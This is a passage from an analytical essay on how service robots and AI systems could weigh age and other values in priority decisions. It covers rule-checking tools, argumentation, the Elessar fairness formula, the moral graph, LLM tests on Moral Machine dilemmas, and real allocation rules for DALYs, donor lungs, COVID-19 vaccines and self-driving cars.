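An advantage of formal rules is that software can check them before anyone uses the robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe tools that look for rules that conflict or are redundant, and for sets of rules that fail to prevent a known harm or are so strict that the robot can't do its job. They apply these tools to a home-care robot. One rule requires it to call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it from calling for four minutes if the user has fallen and refuses help. If the alarm goes off a minute after the fall, the robot can't obey both. The researchers suggest shortening the ban to one minute. An exception for fire would address the cause more directly, since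 someone who refuses help after a fall hasn't refused rescue from a fire.

No such tool can find an exception that nobody has thought of. Townsend and colleagues accept that a list of exceptions is never complete, and propose stopping when further refinement no longer adds confidence. The lift rule has a gap, because it doesn't cover two injured people at a hospital. It also requires the robot to recognise conditions like "emergency" and "highly distressed", and treats each as a yes or no even though it is a matter of degree.

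Rules and personal profiles can work together. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes SLEEC rules as limits on how a system responds to particular conditions, rather than as its overall goals. A robot could use Nadia's ranks in ordinary cases and let the emergency rule override them, much as hard ethics limits soft ethics in the L'Aquila software.

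### Arguments and the values behind them

Value-based argumentation, developed by the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, records reasons rather than verdicts. The designer lists arguments, marks which ones attack which, and labels each with the value it promotes. An audience is anyone with a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

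One argument about who should go first at the lift is that Vera should, because elders deserve respect. A conflicting argument is that Tom should, because standing hurts him. Nadia ranks respect above relief of pain at the airport, so she accepts the argument for Vera there. She reverses the ranking at the hospital and accepts the argument for Tom.

A new fact can change the outcome without any change in her values. If there is a bench beside the lift, Tom doesn't have to stand. Every audience should accept this factual argument, whatever its values, and it defeats the argument about his pain. That leaves the argument for Vera unopposed, so she goes first even at the hospital. The robot can also explain its decision by listing the arguments that remain, which it couldn't do with only a total of 13 against 10.

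The method works poorly when both sides appeal to the same value. If Vera tires easily, both arguments rest on relieving discomfort, so ranking values can't decide between them. The method doesn't combine the weight of separate arguments, so three modest reasons for Tom can all lose to one reason that Nadia ranks higher. Someone also has to think of the arguments in advance, including the one about the bench.

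*Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) lists other ways to handle a conflict that has no right answer: delay the decision, hand it to someone else, give up some goals, or look for new information. At a lift, the robot could ask Tom and Vera whether either of them minds waiting, which takes ten seconds and may settle the matter better than any formula.

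### Agents that weigh several people's values

Nadia's profile leaves out Vera's and Tom's values. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes software agents that take account of everyone a decision affects. Each preference has the form "in context c, value v matters more than value w", and users turn these preferences into weights by rating each value.

For every option, the agent calculates how much of each value each person would lose compared with that person's best option, and multiplies the loss by its weight. S is the sum of these losses, and R is the largest single one. The agent picks the option with the lowest score

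Q = k · (S − S*) / (S⁻ − S*) + (1 − k) · (R − R*) / (R⁻ − R*)

where * marks the smallest value among the options and ⁻ the largest. The number k sets how much the total counts against the worst loss.

Their worked example concerns an app that shares people's locations. Frank, a student, meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank enjoys recognition and has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed of where he is. Harold cares most about privacy. With k = 0.5, the app shares only with Grace.

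| Who sees the location | Total loss | Largest single loss | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

If k were above 0.75, the app would share the location with everyone, because that option has the smallest total loss. Ajmeri and colleagues include the largest loss for fairness, citing John Rawls's principle of making the worst outcome as good as possible. However, the formula uses the largest loss of a single value, not the largest loss to a single person. By the paper's numbers, if the app tells only Grace, Frank loses 5 (2 in pleasure, 2 in recognition and 1 in security) and Harold loses nothing. If it tells everyone, Harold loses 4 and Frank loses 0.5. The chosen option, telling only Grace, therefore leaves the worst-off person with a loss of 5 instead of 4.

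The lift example shows another weakness of the formula. Suppose that at the airport Vera gives a weight of 2 to comfort and 2 to punctuality, and Tom gives 3 to comfort. If Tom goes first, Vera loses 4 in total, and her largest single loss is 2. If Vera goes first, Tom has a single loss of 3. Vera should therefore go first if we compare total losses, but Tom should if we compare the largest single loss. With only two options, each fraction in the formula is either 0 or 1, so putting Tom first scores k, putting Vera first scores 1 − k, and the choice depends only on k. The formula also measures each loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst options, so the length of the wait has no effect. A two-minute delay and a two-hour delay both count as a complete loss.

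To evaluate the system, the researchers asked 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men, whom they would share their location with in eight settings, such as an airport, a library and a night hike. They then simulated 580 agents based on these answers and compared four ways of deciding.

| Method | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
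| Main user's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority choice | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar's average is only about 2 per cent better than the majority method's, but its worst experience is half as bad. In a simulated society of people who worry little about privacy, the majority method had a slightly better average, while Elessar still had the best worst case. The researchers set the utilities themselves to match the students' choices, and Elessar is the only method that explicitly tries to limit the worst loss, so the result shows that the formula does what its designers intended. Finding out whether people consider its decisions fair would require testing it with real users.

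Ajmeri and colleagues contrast their approach, which uses fairness as the standard, with an argument-based design by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, in which an ethical decision is one that all users agree on.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people which values improve on others, instead of combining people's values. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice, where paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. They count one value as wiser than another in a context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with other concerns.

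The researchers tested the idea on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed them about what they thought the reply should take into account, and turned their answers into short descriptions of values.

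Participants then read stories, also by GPT-4, about people who move from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a value higher when the values it improves on also rank high.

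The finished graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. Participants took about 15 minutes. Of these participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position.

The stories may have produced some of this impressive agreement on divisive subjects. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A simple check would be to show half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. The graph is also sparse. Its 100 arrows cover less than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values, so the ranking relies heavily on indirect comparisons.

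The researchers also argue that their process brings out expertise. Women who had considered an abortion expressed the value "informed autonomy" most often, and it rose in the PageRank order as more people took part. But this value appeared in only about 13 of 60 conversations (22 per cent), so this one encouraging case doesn't establish a pattern.

At the lift, one value might be "notice who is older and give way to them", and another "notice who finds it hard to stand". If most people thought that moving from the first to the second was a gain in wisdom at a hospital, the robot there would look for people who find it hard to stand, and would let Tom in. The graph specifies what to look for, but the robot must still work out who qualifies. If Vera has trouble standing too, the robot needs some other way to compare them. The definition of "wiser" also doesn't quite fit Nadia's view. She doesn't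 regard respect for elders as a mistake she has outgrown, since she still acts on it at the airport.

Work on this has been slower than the researchers hoped. In 2024 they were training a model on a larger moral graph and expected to know soon whether users would prefer it. Klingefjord's funding proposal, in *Wise AI*, promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper. The Meaning Alignment Institute released the model that year as *WiseLLama-8B*, without a paper. Its developers trained it on synthetic conversations in which a language model identified what deserved attention. It marks the parts of its answers that a particular value inspired, which makes them easier to inspect. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), by the same group and many others, describes this family of structured value models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

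### Models that learn from examples

Nadia may find it easier to judge cases than to write orders, tables or rules. A preference model learns from such judgments. It gives each claimant a score that depends on both the claimant and the context. Training fits these scores to the recorded choices in the same way that logistic regression fits its weights. A neural network can calculate the score with a far more complicated function than a weighted sum.

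To represent priorities that depend on place, a model that compares scores has to let the place change how much age or injury counts. Suppose that 80 per cent of people put Vera first at the airport and 30 per cent do at the hospital. A model trained on equal numbers of answers from both, without the place as an input, will predict 55 per cent and put Vera first in both places. Adding the same term for the place to each person's score changes nothing, because Vera and Tom are in the same place and the term cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. If Vera's score instead leads Tom's by 1.39 at the airport, and the hospital shifts that lead by −2.23, the model reproduces both percentages.

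A neural network can learn such interactions without anyone specifying them. If it reads text, the description can include the context, as in "at a hospital lift, two people are waiting". The model can then respond to places that no designer listed, such as a ferry or a courthouse.

Its answer there may be sensible, or it may depend on a coincidence in the training examples. If nurses appear in all the hospital cases and none of the airport ones, the model may learn to put injury first when a nurse is present, rather than when the setting is a hospital. Tom would then get in ahead of Vera at the airport whenever a nurse was nearby. No table or rule would reveal this, so a tester would have to change one detail at a time and see how the answers changed.

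### Testing language models on age

General-purpose language models have already learned from vast amounts of human writing, so a designer might skip the training and ask such a model who should go first. The model's priorities may not match people's, and researchers have mostly used the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas to test whether they do.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 10,000 dilemmas that vary nine factors, including young against elderly. Standard models answered all of them, and slower reasoning models answered the first 5,000. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each factor changed the probability of sparing a character, then measured the distance between the model's nine numbers and the human ones:

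distance = √[Σ (model's effect − human effect)²]

This distance is a reasonable summary of overall agreement, but it can hide a disagreement about age. The human effect of youth is 0.49, so a model that ignored age but matched people on everything else would have a distance of 0.49. A model that favoured the young almost as much as people do, but was off by 0.16 on each of the nine factors, would have the same distance. The two models would differ greatly in a decision about Vera and Tom.

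*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses the same nine measures to study whether a model's agreement with people depends on the persona it adopts. A positive number for age means the model favours the young. Imitating a country's priorities this way requires a precise test, because the human age effect ranges only from about 0.4 to 0.6 between countries. The standard error would be about 0.09, almost half that range, with 100 independent age dilemmas for each persona, and about 0.02 with 1,600.

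Refusals can also distort the figures. In the first trials for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer the crash dilemmas because of their safety training. If a model answers 60 of 100 age dilemmas and spares the young in 45, it favours the young in 75 per cent of its answers, the same rate as visitors to the Moral Machine. But that figure leaves out its 40 refusals, which may be the closest it can come to the "treat them equally" option that most people chose in Bigman and Gray's survey. Researchers should report refusals separately, as they would a respondent's "no answer".

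Language makes a difference too, at least for moral questions in general. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' moral judgments with people's in several languages. On all but one of its datasets, the models did best in English. Translation can't fully explain this, because the models also did best in English on a dataset of judgments from native speakers of each language. The study isn't about age, but it suggests that a robot in Beijing could represent local views less well than one in Boston, even if both run the same model.

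Language and country are also easy to confuse. A question in English could come from Britain or Singapore, and a Turkish speaker may live in Berlin. A good test would vary the language of the question and the country in the story independently. It would also include scenarios about lifts, vaccines and ventilators, because a model that matches people's choices in a fatal crash may still fail to match their choices about lifts. Chinese respondents' priorities in the Moral Machine poorly predicted their priorities for vaccines, and there is no reason to expect a model's priorities to carry over more reliably.

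### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What someone must supply | Can it trade off? | How easy is it to inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict orders | An order for each context, a map of contexts, and an order of contexts | No | Easy, if the map is right |
| Conditional preference network | Dependencies and a table for each preference | Hardly, and some outcomes have no ranking | Easy while the tables are small |
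| Rules with exceptions | Meetings with stakeholders, and conditions the machine can detect | Only trade-offs that people wrote in | Easy, and software can check for conflicts |
| Value-based argumentation | Arguments, attacks, and a ranking of values for each context | No, since arguments don't add up | Good, because the reasons are visible |
| Elessar | Weights and utilities for everyone affected | Yes, but it can lose the size of a difference | Moderate, since k and the scaling matter |
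| Moral graph | Interviews and many people's judgments of wisdom | Only through a value that balances others | Good for the graph, harder for a model trained on it |
| Learned model | Many choices from each context | Yes | Poor, and it needs testing case by case |

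## Age in public allocation rules, and which measured preferences a system may follow

Whichever of these methods a designer picks, someone still has to decide how much age should count and whose view to use. Public bodies have reached very different answers for health statistics, donor lungs, vaccines and self-driving cars.

### A year of life at 25 and at 75

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the social choices behind the unit, including how to value time lived at different ages. The standard version gave a year lived at age a the weight

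w(a) = 0.1658 · a · e^(−0.04a)

The factor a raises the weight from zero at birth, and the exponential term lowers it later in life. The weight peaks where 1 − 0.04a = 0, at age 25. A year lived at 25 has a weight of 1.52, compared with 0.68 at age 5 and 0.62 at age 75. One healthy year for a 25-year-old therefore counted about as much as two and a half for a 75-year-old. *The Burden of Tick-Borne Encephalitis in Disability-Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Slovenia* gives productivity as the main reason for weighting by age.

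The weights applied to years of life rather than to deaths, so a death at 25 did not count the most. The table shows how many years a single death added to the total, using figures from *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011* (Mathers and Stevens, 2013). The first two columns are for males and the last is for both sexes. The original method also discounted future years by 3 per cent a year.

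| Age at death | Original, with age weights and discounting | Original, without either | WHO method of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 33.3 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
| 10–14 | 37.3 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| 20–24 | 33.8 | 58.0 | 69.6 |
| 60–64 | 10.2 | 19.7 | 30.3 |
| 80–84 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

Under the original method, the death of a man in his early twenties counted as much as nearly 13 deaths of men in their early eighties. The ratio falls to about 9 without age weights and discounting, and to 5.6 in the WHO version, which assumes that people could live longer and so counts more lost years when an old person dies. Even without age weights, a measure based on lost years counts a young person's death more than an old person's.

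The researchers behind the 2010 edition of the study dropped the age weights after consulting 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists, and the World Health Organization (WHO) followed. Mathers and Stevens explain that the DALY had come to mean a loss of health rather than the social value of that loss. Six months of severe back pain is the same loss of health at 75 as at 25, whatever anyone thinks about whom to treat first. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* gives the more practical reason that dropping the weights made the measure easier to calculate and interpret.

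Other critics objected that the weights themselves had no empirical foundation and did not express actual social values, according to *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years*. *Burden of disease in Thailand* left the weights out on the grounds that children and older people should not be valued less than adults.

Only this last objection bears on who should get treatment. A health service can measure everyone's losses equally and still give some age groups priority. When other researchers proposed a new adjustment for deaths around birth, Murray and colleagues replied that such considerations belong in social priorities rather than in the basic measure of health.

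### Points for being under 18

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. Until 2023, it sorted lung patients into 36 classes by features such as age group, blood type and distance from the donor. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles away could rank below a healthier one 249 miles away because a class boundary fell at 250. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, presented the replacement, a score out of 100 that adds up points for each consideration.

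The table compares four sets of weights, in per cent. The first two come from Alcorn's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2020), and the other two from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). Analysts inferred the old policy's weights from how it ranked patients for adult donors' lungs.

| Consideration | Old policy | Stakeholder exercise | Score from 2023 | Score since May 2026 |
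|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Age under 18 | 4, favouring adults | 22 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Past living organ donor | none | 11 | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance and ease of transport | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The old policy gave adults priority for lungs from adult donors and children priority for lungs from child donors. The 81 per cent weight for distance is high partly because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, the weight would be much smaller, though still the largest.

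In the stakeholder exercise, 196 people compared the considerations in pairs and graded how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). This took them eight minutes on average. About 44 per cent were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients. The weights in the table are calculated by counting six groups of participants equally, so that the hospital professionals do not dominate.

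Priority for children ranked first overall, but the groups disagreed about much else. Hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When survival after a transplant was compared directly with urgency, the general public gave survival 64 per cent of the weight, while the policy of the time gave it 33 per cent. Alcorn told the lung committee not to treat the exercise as a public opinion survey.

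The committee treated these answers as one input among several. In simulations, children's transplant rates were sometimes low when being under 18 had a weight below 10 per cent, and they changed little above 20 per cent. The committee chose 20 per cent to be cautious. Participants wanted a weight of about 12 per cent for past living donors, but the committee chose 5, partly because such patients are very rare on the lung list and any weight given to them would have to be taken from another consideration.

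Miller and Alcorn cite three ethical arguments: fair innings, John Rawls's principle of helping the worst off, and the philosopher Norman Daniels's idea of allocating resources as a prudent person would over a whole life. They add that younger recipients live longer on average. All these arguments could also favour a 25-year-old over a 60-year-old, but the points stop at 18.

Some commenters on the plan wanted a sliding scale because nothing clinical changes on an 18th birthday. The committee replied that points for height already help small children, that federal law requires the network to address the needs of children as a group, and that a scale would first need evidence connecting age with clinical criteria. Patients keep the points if they joined the list before turning 18. The committee acknowledged that this can also be unfair to patients who are referred late, because late referral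 may reflect race or poor access to care.

### What the points are worth

The published formulas let us turn the children's points into exchange ratios. Patients earn points for expected survival in the first five years after a transplant:

points = 23.61 × (expected days alive / 1,826)

Each expected year is worth 4.72 points, so being under 18 counts as much as four extra years of expected survival. For urgency, the formula is

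points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days the patient is expected to live in the coming year without a transplant. Take a 15-year-old who is expected to survive the whole year and so gets no points for urgency. If everything else is equal, an adult draws level only when d is about 24 days.

These ratios were the same before May 2026. The change that month raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The weight on youth fell from 20 to 18.89, but being under 18 still counts as much as four years of expected survival. It used to count twice as much as the largest possible difference in distance, and now counts about 1.25 times as much.

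OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply. The board introduced them as an emergency measure because organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of the official order, and it hoped that shorter distances would make the order easier to follow. The measure lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. OPTN's lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points, according to minutes quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, which is campaigning to reverse the decision.

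Older patients get no points for their age, but age still affects their scores because it is one of the factors used to predict survival both with and without a transplant. At a 2020 meeting reported by OPTN (2020), staff explained that the model of survival after a transplant took account of age above 45, so giving that model more weight would move older patients down the list. The 2023 score gave post-transplant survival more weight relative to urgency.

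About 48 per cent of lung candidates are 60 or older. In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, two transplant directors at Tampa General Hospital, argue that the score already disadvantages older patients with scarred lungs, who may now also lose offers from distant donors. The new weights also reduce the survival points that put these patients behind, so we can't tell the net effect from the weights alone. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, would keep the old weights, but proposed taking any extra points for distance entirely from the children's share.

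### Vaccines and crashes

Britain's first priority list for COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, favoured older people. *Queue questions* (Giubilini, Savulescu and Wilkinson, 2021) describes how the government's advisers put residents of care homes for older adults and their carers first, then everyone aged 80 and over together with health and social care workers, then those aged 75 and over, and so on in descending order of age. The list applied during the first months of vaccination, when doses were scarce.

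The advisers said that mathematical modelling supported this order. Giubilini and colleagues object that modelling can show how to reach a goal only after someone has chosen the goal. They compare a man over 85 with a woman of 70. If infected, he had a 10 to 27 per cent risk of dying and she had a 3 to 11 per cent risk. If saved, he would live about six more years and she would live about 18. Multiplying risk by years gives an expected loss of 0.6 to 1.6 years for him and 0.5 to 2.0 for her. He comes first if the goal is to save lives, but either could come first if the goal is to save years of life.

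Deciding to protect the old doesn't settle whom to vaccinate. Flu vaccine works better in children than in the elderly and reduces transmission, so vaccinating children can protect their grandparents. Giubilini and colleagues point out that a COVID-19 vaccine with the same properties might have justified vaccinating the young or carers first. A survey that asks only who should get the first dose would mix up whom respondents want to protect with whom they think should be vaccinated to achieve that.

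Germany chose to ignore age in its rules for self-driving cars. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under the ninth, cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission could only advise, but since 2021 German road traffic law has required autonomous vehicles to give no extra weight to personal characteristics when they cannot avoid endangering someone's life.

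Official rules therefore favor older people for some resources and younger people for others, as survey respondents do, and mostly for the same reasons. Crashes may justify a stricter rule on using age than treatment allocation does, because a car that picks its victim by age harms someone who might otherwise have been safe.

### The case for following users

The lung network ran a consultation, several rounds of simulations and a legal review before it gave youth a number. A service robot with an ethical profile relies on a few taps on a phone. The argument for letting it do so has three premises:

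1. People are entitled to have their ethical values reflected in what a system does on their behalf.
2. Measured preferences, recorded separately for each context, capture those values.
3. No stronger claim stands in the way.

Therefore, the system should act on its users' measured preferences.

Autili and colleagues give the main reason to believe the first premise. The law usually leaves several defensible ways of behaving, and regulations can't determine which one to choose. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules limit where it may fly, but not how much it may disturb wildlife or intrude on residents' privacy to collect better data, and the acceptable balance may vary with the season and the place. A designer who fixes this balance in advance imposes their own values on everyone else.

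### When someone else bears the cost

The first premise is most convincing when users give up something of their own. If Alice wants her robot to let elderly people go ahead of her, she gives up her own place in the queue. The premise is less convincing when her ranks make someone else wait longer, because an entitlement to live by one's own values does not normally include making strangers live by them. Similarly, when a drone follows its owner's preferences, the people it films lose privacy.

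The negotiation between the L'Aquila robots partly addresses this. Bob may lose his turn because of his own values or because he came second, but never because of Alice's values alone.

This protection covers only people who have a profile. A tourist without the app, or a child, has no ranks, so the robot would have to assess their claims using Alice's ranks. It would be fairer for the robot to use her ranks only when they lead her to give up her turn, and to apply the default rule in every other case. Autili and colleagues say that a system should also negotiate the views of people it merely affects, but a robot can't negotiate with someone whose views it doesn't have.

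Transplant patients, like the tourist, can't refuse to yield, so no individual doctor's or patient's preference profile should set the order. The first premise holds only in a narrower form. People may decide by their own values what they themselves give up, but when a rule requires others to give something up, those others need a say in it.

### Whether the numbers capture anyone's values

Mistaken beliefs, wording and random error all affect measured preferences, and people sometimes change their answers within days. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or neither. They think it should follow changes that come from reflection but not from fatigue.

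These are reasons to measure users' preferences carefully, but not to ignore them. A designer who ignores them still has to choose a weight for age, and may only be guessing. How accurate the measurements need to be depends on how much harm an error would do. If a robot misjudges Alice's view about the lift, somebody waits two minutes, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a system that allocates lungs.

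Another difficulty is that the result of the lung exercise depends on whom the researchers count. Survival after a transplant would have had nearly twice the weight of urgency if they had asked only the general public, but slightly less weight than urgency if they had asked only hospital professionals. Each result may accurately describe the values of the people who gave it, so better measurement can't decide between them.

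### Discrimination, ageing and majorities

Putting someone last because of their age can be unlawful. By definition, soft preferences operate only within the law, so a profile can never authorise illegal discrimination, but somebody still has to work out what the law allows. In Britain, for example, the Equality Act 2010 allows less favourable treatment because of age if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Whether a shopping centre's robot meets that standard is a legal question about the shopping centre, and its visitors' opinions can't settle it. A cautious designer would check the law for each setting first, and offer users an entry for age only where the law permits one.

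A second reply is that everyone ages, so a rule that favours one age group can benefit everyone in turn, whereas a rule that favours one race always benefits the same people. Someone who gives up a bus seat at 20 can expect to be offered one at 80. Daniels's account also relies on this, since a prudent person could accept less at one stage of life in return for more at another.

The reply works only if the rule lasts long enough for people to take their turns. A patient who was 60 when the lung score began in 2023 is disadvantaged by the points children receive, but never had the chance to receive them. A pandemic is also too short for anyone to experience its rules at several ages. Turn-taking would justify priority for the old as easily as for the young, so it can show that a rule is fair but gives no reason to choose it.

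Popularity is not a sufficient reason either. The Dutch respondents who put 77-year-olds behind 27-year-olds for intensive care put unemployed people even further behind nurses. Anyone who thinks majority support justifies the age ranking has to explain why it doesn't also justify the employment ranking, since hardly anyone would accept "most people preferred it" as a reason to refuse an unemployed patient a bed.

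Majorities can reasonably choose between options that are defensible on other grounds. The lung committee did roughly this when it relied on law and ethical argument to decide to favour children, and on the stakeholders' answers and the simulations to decide by how much. A shopping centre could do the same by ruling out priorities based on wealth or race, then asking its visitors how much weight to give age, injury and urgency.

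The original argument is therefore too strong. A system may follow its users' preferences about age when the law leaves the choice open, losing out does little harm, and the people who might lose out have had a say. Decisions about lifts and queues meet these conditions much better than decisions about ventilators or crashes.

### Telling a relevant change from an arbitrary one

Suppose a robot meets these conditions and finds that a user gives elderly people high priority in one place and low priority in another. The user may have good reasons for the difference, or it may come from carelessness or bias. Three tests can help tell which.

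The system should check whether the person can name a relevant difference in the claimants, in what they stand to gain or lose, or in the chooser's responsibilities. For example, "standing is harder for her" qualifies, but "the question was on the second page" does not. Because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, the system should also check that the stated reason predicts the person's other choices. If the reason is frailty, the person should also favour a frail 30-year-old over a fit one.

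To test whether a preference survives reflection, the system could repeat the question after a week, correct any mistaken facts, and show the user the best argument on the other side. If the preference disappears, it was probably a slip or a misunderstanding. This test isn't enough by itself, because a firmly held prejudice could also survive it.

*Would the person accept the rule without knowing their own age?* This test uses the veil of ignorance again, here to detect self-interest. Impartial people can still disagree about age, so the test should be whether this person could accept the rule from behind the veil, not whether everybody would.

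Someone might let a 75-year-old go ahead of a 30-year-old at the lift but give the last ventilator to the 30-year-old, even if both would gain 20 years from it. She explains that waiting a couple of minutes for the lift is harder for the older person, whereas whoever doesn't get the ventilator dies, and the younger person has had far less life. She gives the same answers a week later.

She could accept both rules if she didn't know her own age. At the lift, she would give up a little time when she is young and get it back when she is old. With the ventilator, if the younger patient is saved, the two die at 50 and 75. If the older patient is saved, they die at 30 and 95. The average age at death is 62.5 either way, but saving the younger patient avoids a death at 30. Someone who cares only about the average would be indifferent, so the tests permit her preference but don't require it.

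The variation in her preferences passes the tests, though the first test suggests a correction. She favoured elderly people at the lift because waiting is hard for them, so the robot should also ask her about other people who find it hard to stand. Passing the tests doesn't entitle a hospital to apply her view about ventilators, since the consequences would fall on other people.

Suppose a 30-year-old office worker ranks the elderly 4 at the lift in the morning and 1 in the evening. He explains that he is tired after work and wants to get home. Old people are tired in the evening too, so his reason describes what he wants for himself, not a difference between the claims. When the robot asks again the next morning, he gives the elderly a 4 for both times of day. He would also have no reason to accept the lower rank if he might turn out to be the 80-year-old waiting at six in the evening.

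The evening rank fails all three tests, so the robot should go back to 4. It should tell him so and let him object, because a system that silently corrects its users replaces their values with the designer's. Autili and colleagues suggest that designers specify in advance how a system will collect, update and enforce preferences, and that specification could include these tests. Part of his complaint may also be worth keeping. If he thinks exhausted people deserve some priority, he can add that to his profile, where it will count for the 80-year-old as well.
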